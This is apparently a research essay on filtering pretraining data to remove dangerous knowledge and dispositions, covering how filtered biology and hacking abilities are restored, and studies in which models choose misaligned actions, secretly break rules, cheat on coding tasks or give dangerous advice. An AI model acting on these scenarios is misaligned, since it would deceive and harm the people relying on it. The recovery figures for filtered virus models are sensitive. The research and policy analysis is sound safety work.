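Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had withheld, until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the compute this took for viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses, on which performance recovered most slowly. An exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP. The costs assume $4 an hour for an H100 running at 34% of its maximum speed.

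| Parameters | Compute for full recovery | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 exaFLOP | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOP | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOP | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOP | $47–79 |

Performance on the viruses of most concern recovered sooner. At 650 million parameters, recovery on the pathogens of concern took 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOP, or about $4 to $6 of computing. Performance on the other human viruses and influenza A had caught up by the first measurement, after about $2 of computing. Recovery slightly worsened the models' predictions about non-viral proteins. When Maiwald and colleagues trained the recovered 3-billion-parameter model further on laboratory data, it almost exactly matched an unfiltered model trained the same way.

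They suggest that the rising compute requirement could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The results for the two largest models give this only limited support. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter one, so processing the same amount of text would take about 17 to 19 exaFLOP, which is within the measured range. The larger model may therefore have needed no more text than the smaller one.

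The result also seems to contradict Rathi and Radford, who found that larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. This is probably partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning became a smaller share, while Maiwald and colleagues gave models of every size the same amount of pretraining text.

The protein study has some weaknesses. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for less than a third as many steps as the original ESM-2 models. Their tests measured how well the models predicted viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how those scores relate to a person's ability to cause harm.

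### Why the price of compute says little

All these figures leave out the cost of finding and preparing the fine-tuning data. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge this, and think the omission is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. For other subjects, the data may be the main expense.

AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an article for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that the computing needed to train it cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. The price of computing would make little difference to someone who lacked that database.

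For weapons too, if the missing knowledge is in published papers, an attacker can collect them, and the $50 estimate is roughly right. If it is in a few restricted reports, or in the habits of experienced laboratory workers who never wrote it down, no amount of compute will put it into a model. The effect of filtering probably lasts longest in this second case, but the corpus held little of that material to begin with.

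The documents that a good filter removes are almost ideal for teaching a model the removed knowledge, because they are already sorted by subject. The *Deep Ignorance* team decided not to release its removed documents, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld their viral data, filtered models and fine-tuning code. A law requiring every large developer to filter its data would leave each with such a collection to delete or guard.

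Restoring removed knowledge also takes skill, which an estimate in chip-hours omits, and the skill required is falling. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, partly undid Evo 2's filtering in a weekend for about $760, with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Black, a specialist, had needed several weeks for similar work, although Lukosiute could draw on research published in the meantime.

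The model became clearly better at predicting the viruses it had been fine-tuned on, but its improvement on other human viruses was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues also think the misuse risk from Evo 2 is low even after such fine-tuning, because other public models outperform it. But the case shows that a developer can no longer count on the fine-tuning being too difficult for most people. Righetti and colleagues conclude that governments should control access to the most dangerous new datasets, which an agent's programming skill cannot replace.

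### Documents supplied to the model

A user can also supply the missing knowledge without changing the weights, by giving the model a document that contains it. Language models can answer questions about whatever is in their context, the text they are currently processing. A search tool can add a document to the context without the user having to find it.

*Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the abstracts but, like the unfiltered model, did well when given the right one. Adding circuit breaking to filtering helped, because the models then often failed to use the abstract. But every defence tested failed when the models were both fine-tuned and given the abstracts.

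For this reading test, the team had asked for questions that a person with no training could easily answer from the abstract, so a high score shows that a filtered model can find a stated fact. Planning an experiment from forty conflicting papers also requires background knowledge that a filtered model might lack.

Rathi and Radford's work hints at this. Their token-filtered models could repeat medical words from a prompt but almost always misused them, and were poor at distinguishing neurology texts from infectious disease texts. However, those models were small, and a stronger one could first learn the basics from an introductory textbook.

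In 2025, the *Deep Ignorance* paper played down this route in a footnote, arguing that a model that searches for dangerous information adds little if a person can search for it themselves. O'Brien has since withdrawn that argument, saying it reflected the chatbots of the time. By autumn 2026, agents were running O'Brien's experiments around the clock and were a tremendous help even to someone who already knew how to program. A document that a novice could find but not act on may be far more useful to an agent that can carry out long tasks. O'Brien now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering.

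A developer could remove dangerous pages from its own search tool, but this would not stop a user from uploading a file with the same information, or someone else from connecting an open-weight model to the web.

### Inference from what remains

After a filter removes the documents that state a fact, other documents may still imply it. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues showed that language models can sometimes combine such hints to infer the fact. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris, although no training document had said so. Such inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge in practice from data that had passed a filter.

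Maiwald and colleagues have since reported mixed evidence from proteins. They fine-tuned their most broadly filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting mutations in viral proteins, and 33% of the gap on a second set of viral tests. Training on data that the filter allowed thus restored part of the ability that filtering had removed. But an unfiltered model given the same extra training also improved, and it stayed well ahead.

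By contrast, the 650-million-parameter models did not compensate for a missing virus family by learning from the others. When a filter removed only some families, performance fell on those families but mostly not on the rest. Maiwald and colleagues find this encouraging for proposals to restrict data on the most dangerous families, since it suggests that a model needs examples of a family to predict it.

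Tests of a model's output can also miss knowledge held in its hidden layers. The data company Scale, which studied Evo 2 with several universities and research groups, warns that harmful knowledge may persist in those layers of a filtered biological model, where common techniques can recover it. Evo 2 was not trained on the excluded genomes, so any such knowledge in its hidden layers must come from related organisms or from viruses that the filter missed.

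A model might also work out removed knowledge by reasoning. A commenter on O'Brien's summary of *Deep Ignorance* asked what would happen if a user, without mentioning a bomb, asked for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. The commenter argued that developers could prevent the model from reasoning its way to an answer only by removing general chemistry and physics or by weakening its problem-solving ability, which customers pay for.

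The objection matters mainly for frontier models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised models. In laboratory tests, some of the designs appeared to bind their targets.

This result makes it more plausible that broad ability can stand in for specialised training. But OpenAI was not testing a filtered model, and the result does not distinguish what the models worked out from what they had read. Settling the question would require training a frontier-scale model on data with a subject removed, then testing how much of that subject the model could reconstruct.

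### Synthetic data and unfiltered teachers

Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. If the generating model was trained on unfiltered data, its text can bring back what the filter removed. For example, a model asked for thousands of biology lessons may include a passage on enhancing a virus simply because its training data covered the subject. A filter applied only to the web corpus will miss that passage.

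Distillation does the same thing more directly. One model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student trains on the teacher's answers, which a classifier can screen just as it screens web pages. In another version, the student also learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token.

Filtering is harder when a student model trains on the teacher's probabilities for each word, not just its text. Suppose a harmless sentence about a vaccine ends with the word "stable". The teacher's probabilities also cover the other words that could have appeared there, and they reflect what the teacher learned in training about the vaccine and the virus. A document classifier checks only the sentence. It is unknown how much dangerous knowledge could pass to a student this way.

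A student model distilled from an unfiltered teacher can probably learn what was filtered from its own training data, since passing on knowledge is the purpose of distillation, but no published experiment appears to measure how much of a filtered subject returns. The closest evidence is that a student can evidently inherit gaps in its teacher's knowledge. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Lee and colleagues showed in 2025 that a new model distilled from a teacher that had undergone unlearning could match one trained only on harmless data. Their models were small, with at most 500 million parameters.

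Later stages of training can also reintroduce a removed subject. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, it removed cybersecurity data from both the training corpus and the reinforcement learning environments, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), summarising a Reuters report. A model that practises breaking into systems during reinforcement learning can acquire the skill even if its pretraining text never described it. A minimum-compute rule that covered only pretraining data would miss this stage.

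An attacker who lacks documents for fine-tuning could also ask an unfiltered model to write them, or have an agent assemble them from the appendices of published papers, a possibility that Righetti and colleagues raise for biological data. The durability of one developer's filter therefore depends partly on what other developers release. This is some reason to prefer a legal duty to voluntary filtering, because a duty would cover every developer within the law's reach, though it would not cover models that are already public or that come from outside that reach.

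### If monitoring is needed anyway

In forum discussions of filtering for weapons knowledge, critics have argued that even a perfect filter would leave a way for the knowledge to return. Such a filter would remove every trace of the dangerous subject from the weights and damage nothing else, but an agent built on the model could still search for the information, read it and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer must either train the model not to do so or monitor what it does when it is used. The critics conclude that the filter seems unnecessary if those measures work and doesn't help if they fail.

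The argument is strong for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but it is incomplete because monitoring is not all-or-nothing. Real monitors catch some attempts and miss others. Refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model, as Anthropic acknowledges. A successful jailbreak of a filtered model yields less, and the attacker has to supply the missing information through a search or a long chain of reasoning, both of which the developer can monitor. Filtering also limits what someone gains by stealing the weights.

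*Deep Ignorance* adds that filtering can support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. If researchers try hard to extract or restore the knowledge and fail, that is good evidence that the model lacked it to begin with. This evidence would reveal little about what the model could do with a search tool, so a safety case for an agent would need more evidence.

Casper and colleagues explain that users of an open-weight model can switch off any external filter, and that nobody can monitor all the copies or recall them. Any protection the model has must therefore be in its weights when it is released. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users and encourage self-harm. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because that model is open-weight and is downloaded more than three million times a month.

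This reply answers the objection that filtering is redundant, but it makes filtering the only safeguard in the setting where it is easiest to undo. A person who can run an open-weight model without a monitor can also fine-tune it and connect it to a search engine. O'Brien accepts this and now calls filtering alone insufficient for open-weight safety. The benefit of filtering is that a person who wants the knowledge must find data and learn to use it, or have an agent do so, instead of typing a question. That will stop some people, but fewer as agents improve, and a model released today has to withstand the agents of later years.

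Filtering can leave much of a model's hacking ability intact, as Moonshot's new Kimi model shows. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes it as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class whose weights the company planned to publish. According to InternetUA, the filtered version scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% without the mitigations. The filtered version failed twice as often but was still better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model. These results came before anyone outside the company had tried to restore the lost ability.

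## Removing ideas and dispositions rather than facts

Moonshot's Kimi model could still hack after the company removed cybersecurity data, probably in part because attacking software draws on ordinary programming skill. Text about deception, manipulation and seizing power overlaps with ordinary writing far more than text about hacking does. Some writers still want to filter it out, hoping that a model that has read little about lying will be less inclined to lie.

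A filter can change only what a model reads. At best it removes a concept, such as an understanding of how one person makes another believe something false. The developer then has to hope that this also removes the disposition to deceive. People can easily have the concept without the disposition. Fraud investigators, for example, understand deception better than most people but do not usually deceive others.

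### Why a concept is hard to find

Deception is harder to identify in text than a protocol for growing a bacterium. The protocol includes the organism, growth medium and temperature, and usually appears in a scientific paper or manual, so a trained reader can recognize it from the page alone. Deception has no vocabulary of its own and appears in *Othello*, histories of wartime intelligence, advice columns and children's stories. "I was at my sister's on Tuesday" could be true or a lie depending on the novel, and a classifier couldn't distinguish the two without the rest of the plot. A blocklist containing "lie" and "betray" would mostly flag texts that describe or condemn deception, and would miss a con artist's letter that avoids such words.

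People would also disagree about the labels. A bluff at poker, a surprise party and a general's feint all make someone believe something false, but people might disagree about whether to label them as deception. Texts about power are also hard to label, since a history of how the Roman Republic fell can serve as a warning to citizens or as a guide to seizing power.

*Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a proposal written for a course on AI alignment, would leave these judgements to a language model. The model would score each passage on how likely it is to show an unwanted behaviour, such as deception or power-seeking. Software would delete the highest-scoring passages, and the model would rewrite those with middling scores. The proposal estimates that reading the whole corpus this way would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3, a much larger share than the published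 pathogen filters needed. Nobody has yet trained a model on the resulting data.

Unlike deletion, rewriting can introduce falsehoods into the training data. A model trained on a history of Watergate with the cover-up taken out, for example, would learn false history. The proposal itself includes the caveat that a model trained without deceptive language might become worse at detecting deception, which would matter to anyone using it to check contracts or screen email for fraud.

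Even a perfect filter for deception would leave material from which a model could rebuild the concept. To follow a story in which one character knows something another does not, a model has to track who believes what. It also has to learn that people act on their beliefs and want others to act in certain ways. From this, it could easily infer that people can influence what others do by giving them false beliefs. Preventing that inference would mean removing most fiction and every account of an honest misunderstanding.

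### What it would take to remove loss aversion

Loss aversion, one of the ideas on Skladany's list of banned research, is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Someone with this tendency may turn down a coin toss that wins them £110 on heads and loses them £100 on tails. Harmon's *Loss aversion* (2025) describes it as a key component of prospect theory, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of risky decisions. Harmon adds that advertisers use it by stressing what customers stand to lose if they do not buy.

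The idea reaches a training corpus in several forms, and they get steadily harder to find.

| Kind of text | Example | What a filter could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and textbooks | A paper on prospect theory | Terms such as "loss aversion" and "endowment effect" |
| Practical advice | A guide telling shopkeepers to advertise what customers will miss | The general sense of the passage, with many errors |
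| The technique in use | "Offer ends Sunday" | Little that separates it from other advertising |
| People behaving this way | A homeowner who refuses to sell for less than the purchase price | Nothing |

A blocklist could remove most of the research. The model might then be unable to give the effect's name or size, or cite the experiments. Removing the practical advice would take out much of what people have written about marketing, negotiation and insurance. The technique itself appears in advertisements, election leaflets and charity appeals, which make up a good part of the web.

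The text left after filtering would still imply loss aversion. To predict how customers' complaints continue, a model has to learn that people protest more about a £5 price rise than they celebrate a £5 cut. Learning this asymmetry lowers the training loss even if no document names it. Skladany concedes that a model might discover human weaknesses from the way people communicate, and this concession seems to apply especially to loss aversion.

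A model trained without behavioural economics could probably still write "last chance to save" but not explain to a customer why the phrase works, which is nearly the reverse of what Skladany wants. Skladany's essay would exempt some medical and public health research and specialised teaching tools, but not the general-purpose chatbot that most people use. The effect on the model is a prediction, since no published experiment appears to have tested this kind of filtering, but researchers have tried removing a different idea, that of an AI that turns against people.

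### Training a model without stories about bad AI

A language model asked to act as an AI assistant has to predict what an AI assistant would do. Its training data contain many accounts of how AIs behave, including films about murderous computers and research papers about models that deceive their developers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that a model can pick up bad behaviour from such accounts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*.

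They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- The unfiltered model was trained on ordinary web text, with whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- The filtered model was trained without documents that a blocklist had flagged, either for discussing AI or for mentioning intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, in a negative way. The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the main pretraining data.
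- A third model was trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs behaving badly, which made up about 1% of its data.
- A fourth was trained on the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents about AIs facing similar temptations and behaving well.

The synthetic documents took the form of news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film plots. Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents only for the scenarios drawn from articles, so that they could use those drawn from a textbook to see whether any effect carried over. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned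 action.

| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even though the model given those examples was also trained on all the usual stories about dangerous machines. A model trained with both changes did about as well as the one with good examples alone, so filtering added little once the good examples were included.

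A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, because each scenario has two options and the test presents them in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% and the 51% produced by the bad examples are therefore weak evidence of a bad disposition. The bad examples also had no effect on the textbook scenarios. The evidence that accounts of AI shape a model's choices comes mainly from the two interventions that pushed the score well below half.

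Every model then went through the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action in 34% of the article scenarios, and the model trained on good examples did so in 9%. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad examples now also did better than the unfiltered one. Good examples also worked when Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1% of training. After post-training, that model's misalignment rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by two to four percentage points with good examples and by about one with filtering.

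Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model did less well because it had read very little about AIs in high-stakes situations. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so a model can learn from them what the temptation looks like as well as how to respond. Tice and colleagues do not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI from training data, mainly because they worry that a model trained without it would reason much less well about AI, and so would be poor at assisting alignment research and at advising policymakers and the public on the risks. The tests of general ability were not designed to detect that loss. They still think filtering could be useful for narrower material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

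Writing good examples also takes compute. The largest model used to write them, among those with a published size, had 32 billion parameters. If it had written all 5.5 billion tokens, the writing would have taken about 1.5% as much compute as training the model trained on them. That would exceed a 1% minimum, but none of it would count under a rule that counted only filtering.

The finding may not carry over to commercial models. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI tested the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good AIs, another on 230,000 about bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

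On the original scenarios, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents behaved similarly on most tests, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. In tests of agents, which included opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on coding tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI had no good explanation for why the bad documents sometimes led to better behaviour, but suggested that they might make failures more noticeable to the model and so easier to train away. OpenAI did not test filtering, but its results weaken the case for using the two-option scenarios to measure how a deployed agent will act, which affects the filtering result as much as the others.

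### Why a model may need to see bad examples

Research on toxic language (insults, threats and slurs) had already raised doubts about removing bad examples. Developers have filtered toxic text for years, and models trained on less of it produce less of it. But it can also be harder to teach these models how to respond when a user brings up the subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* attributes this finding to Longpre and colleagues (2024), Li and colleagues (2025) and Maini and colleagues (2025). Models that had seen more toxic text could be better at recognising it, which they must do before they can refuse a toxic request.

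Minder, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found something similar in early results from models with 1.7 billion parameters. They removed harmful documents from one model's training data, gave it the same post-training as an unfiltered model, and attacked both with five sets of prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The filtered model was no safer, and possibly slightly less safe.

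Rathi and Radford's medical models seem to contradict this, because the model trained with medical tokens blanked out learned to refuse health questions better than an unfiltered model did. Their explanation is that a model never trained to predict words like "catheter" or "botulism" can treat them as unfamiliar, and refusing medical questions then requires little more than telling familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A simple classifier fitted to the models' internal vectors separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. This explanation reconciles the two results, because toxic remarks consist mostly of familiar words used in a different way, so a model can't recognize them by unfamiliar vocabulary.

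On this account, deception and manipulation should behave like toxicity. Manipulative messages use the same words as honest ones, so a model that had seen few examples of manipulation would have no unfamiliar vocabulary to recognize it by. Nobody has tested this prediction directly. The medical result also depended on filtering tokens, not whole documents. A law that required developers to remove a concept by filtering documents would therefore use a less suitable method than the one behind the medical result, on a target less suited to filtering.

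### Keeping the text and marking it

If models need bad examples, a developer can leave them in the corpus and teach the model how to regard them. Minder and colleagues did this by adding short first-person reflections to 10% of the training documents. Half of the documents they chose were harmful and half were benign. Each reflection comments on its document in light of a written set of values, and follows the same special token that later marks the start of the assistant's turn in a conversation. The model therefore learns to associate that token with a character who holds those values, while still learning about the world from the documents.

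Attacks succeeded against the resulting model 1.7% of the time on average, a 63% reduction from the unfiltered model. The benefit disappeared when post-training marked the assistant's turn with a different token, and the model was then slightly less safe than the unfiltered model given the same post-training. Saving all the reflections for the end of pretraining worked less well than spreading them throughout. By contrast, Tice and colleagues found that starting late with good examples reduced the benefit only slightly.

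Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe in *Model Spec Midtraining* how they train models on synthetic documents about their intended values, after pretraining but before the fine-tuning that teaches them to behave well. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on. This result, like those of Minder and colleagues, suggests that a developer can influence a disposition without withholding any concept from the model.

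*Alignment Pretraining* describes an early attempt at a more ambitious approach, which was to leave discussion of AI unfiltered and attach the assistant to a new token with no connection to HAL 9000 and similar characters. This attempt did less well than the main set of good examples. The paper suggests this was because it used long stories, which contained perhaps a twentieth as many direct descriptions of how the AI should behave.

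Several members of that team later tried attaching the bad behaviour to a token instead. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a token that stands for a quarantine mode. They trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs may misbehave in quarantine mode but behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice while an instruction placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without that instruction.

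The marking partly worked. The model gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the quarantine documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rate was 17% instead of 41%. Harmless habits from the same fine-tuning, such as answering in German, still carried over to normal use.

But the special token did not fully contain the behaviour. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was "in quarantine mode", without the token, raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" raised it to 38% and 43%. The developer had created a token with no previous meaning, but the model still connected it to related words, and the same tendency makes a filtered concept easy to rebuild.

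Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of training documents and higher with 1.8 billion, possibly because the descriptions of bad behaviour began to outweigh the condition attached to them. The same method did not work consistently on a model with 30 billion parameters and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. A simpler method, which requests bad advice with an ordinary instruction during fine-tuning and then removes the instruction, reduced dangerous advice further and did about as well on the broader tests. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their approach is not ready for developers to rely on.

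### Models that stop at a date

Some researchers have tried to exclude all text written after a certain year from a model's training data. They usually do this for historical or scientific reasons, such as to see whether the model can anticipate later events or inventions, but their results also show how completely a filter can keep something out. A date should be an easy criterion because the order of years is indisputable and libraries record when books appeared.

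In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They filtered the corpus with a classifier for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through a wrong catalogue date or a modern editor's introduction to an old book. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages can also insert present-day facts.

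*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured such leaks by asking several date-limited models, including the paper's own TypewriterLM, about 1,744 historical events. The table counts an answer as correct if it showed knowledge of the event that wasn't in the question, even if it didn't give the right year.

| Model | Last year of text | Events up to that year recalled | Later events recalled |
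|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (chat version) | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (larger instruction set) | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (chat version) | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The leaks are small, about nine events from after the cut-off for Talkie and seven for TypewriterLM, partly because the models recall little of anything. The model that best recalled events from before its cut-off also leaked the most, and Luo and colleagues expect leakage to get worse as such models grow.

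Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to the way library records date journals. The recorded date can be the year the series began, so a filter that relied on it could mistake a volume from the 1960s for a Victorian one.

These tests cover facts, which an examiner can check by date. Luo and colleagues warn that their model may also have absorbed social values from after 1913, which is hard to detect because someone would have to elicit particular responses and judge them. They took unusual care to prevent this during fine-tuning. Answers from a modern chatbot would have brought in modern attitudes and phrasing, so they allowed only answers built from the words of a historical source, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". Levine and colleagues used a current Claude model to judge Talkie's answers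 during training, and an earlier version of Talkie wrote in listicles after this training.

Talkie also shows, on a small scale, how a model can handle an idea that its corpus lacks. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, but when Levine and colleagues gave the model several short Python programs, it could sometimes write another. In one case, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, it correctly wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples, and it did far worse than a model trained on the web. Still, it seems to have applied the old idea of undoing an operation to a subject absent from its corpus.

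A cut-off date doesn't remove concepts that predate it. A corpus that ends in 1913 can exclude every paper on AI deception and still contain *Frankenstein*, in which a created being turns on its maker, and Machiavelli's advice on when a prince should break a promise. Removing those ideas would require a filter for the behaviour itself.

Such a filter would be hard to build, which fits Bengio and colleagues' finding that filtering works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Medicine has its own vocabulary and literature, which a classifier can learn to recognise. But no boundary separates text that teaches a model to flatter, manipulate or deceive from text that teaches it to recognise those behaviours, and no amount of scanning would create one.

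## How a rule could be written, and what existing rules require

A law needs a category that officials and developers can both recognise, which counts against requiring filtering for deception or manipulation. For a clearer category, legislators could require developers to spend a set amount of compute on filtering, to follow a set procedure, or to show that the trained model lacks a particular ability.

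We can compare these using a hypothetical company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 20 trillion tokens, as in the earlier example. The law it must follow is aimed at methods for making pathogens more dangerous. The company already has a decent filter, a 4-billion-parameter classifier that reads every document once. This takes 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.16% of training compute.

### A duty to spend

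If the law sets the minimum at 1%, the company has to use another 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP on filtering. It could switch to a classifier with 25 billion parameters, which might catch slightly more. It could also run the old classifier over the same corpus six more times, which would produce the same scores each time.

The company could also waste compute in less obvious ways. If its classifier used instructions as long as those of Idahl and colleagues, and an engineer made the software reprocess them for every document, each document would take about 15 times as much compute. This would raise the company's figure from 0.16% to 2.4% without changing any of the filter's decisions. An inspector would struggle to call this cheating, because the chips would actually have done the calculations.

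The rule rewards the use of compute, so it gives no credit for methods that need little. A blocklist uses almost no compute and would contribute almost nothing toward the requirement, but in *Deep Ignorance* the blocklist alone removed about as much knowledge as the blocklist and classifier together. Methods that steer unwanted knowledge into reserved parameters and then delete those parameters would also get no credit, because the deletion takes almost no compute and the steps before it are ordinary training. Even the scan that labels the text might not count if the law defined filtering as removal, because the developer removes nothing from the corpus. A company that preferred this method would also have to run 10^24 FLOP of filtering it didn't need.

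Legislators could exempt any method that works equally well, but a company claiming the exemption would then have to prove how well its method worked. A spending rule is appealing because nobody has to measure that.

When a classifier labels safety and 17 other properties in one pass, as the propella models do, the law would also have to specify whether all the compute for that pass counts towards the required minimum or only an eighteenth of it.

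Developers could afford the required compute. At the training speed and the price of $4 per chip-hour used earlier, 10^24 FLOP comes to about 500,000 chip-hours, or $2 million, for a training run that costs $200 million. A university that trained a model with 10^22 FLOP would have to spend about 50 chip-hours, or $200. The paperwork would cost it far more, but a threshold could exempt it.

A fixed percentage would become outdated. For a run of 10^28 FLOP, 1% is 10^26 FLOP, as much as the imagined company's entire training run uses now, and by then better classifiers may need less compute than today's. Developers are also using more and more compute for reinforcement learning. If the law counted that compute as training, the minimum would rise even though there was no more text to filter.

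The rule could still improve filtering. A company that has to use the compute anyway has no reason to economise on scanning, and some of its engineers would presumably rather improve the filter than run it repeatedly to meet the requirement. However, expert labels would cost as much as before, and compute is rarely what limits a large developer's filter.

### Promises to spend on safety

OpenAI once made a similar promise voluntarily. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI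 had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

Even if OpenAI's promise had been law, its wording would have made it hard to enforce. It covered 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total compute grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%. The promise also didn't specify when in the four years the team would get its share, so until 2027 OpenAI could have answered any complaint by saying the rest was still to come.

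A statute could set the date and the total, and attach a penalty. The episode gives some support to the case for a law over a pledge, since a company short of chips will be tempted to take them from teams that bring in no revenue. But the pledge was better designed than a minimum-compute rule in one respect, because it let researchers decide how to use the compute.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made a larger demand in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*. They called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. This money could pay for a virologist's time as well as chips. But because safety and ethical use cover many kinds of work, a company could easily relabel commercial spending as safety spending. For example, training a chatbot to follow instructions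 makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could count the whole expense as safety.

A filtering law could adopt some of this breadth by counting toward the required spending expert labelling, comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models, and attempts to restore the knowledge that filtering removed. The company would then have useful ways to spend its $2 million, but officials would have to judge which expenses were genuine, and the rule would be much less simple.

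### A duty to follow a procedure

The second kind of law would require the company to take certain steps. These might include writing a definition of the forbidden subject, having specialists label examples, training a classifier that reaches 95% recall on them, scanning every document, and keeping records for an inspector. A developer could not comply by searching for ten words and reporting that it had filtered its data. A filter that used little compute would still count if it took the prescribed form.

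A rule that requires a procedure encourages steps that leave a record, but the record proves little about whether the filtering worked. Chen and colleagues' two-step filter failed to reduce weapons knowledge even though its classifiers scored well. The imagined company could get the same result in good faith. It could also deliberately choose easy examples, so that its classifier reached 95% recall on textbook cases but missed everything else.

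Most of the work of following a procedure, such as writing definitions, training staff and keeping logs, is about the same for a small model as for a large one, so the burden falls more heavily on small companies.

A rule that prescribes a procedure also tends to preserve the methods in use when it was written. A 2024 law would probably have required developers to filter whole documents, even after Rathi and Radford showed that filtering individual tokens can work better.

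### China's filtering standards

China already has rules of this second kind. TC260, the technical committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, issued *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. Companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public must file them with the authorities, and under TC260-003 they are to assess themselves against its requirements and submit the results. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect that November.

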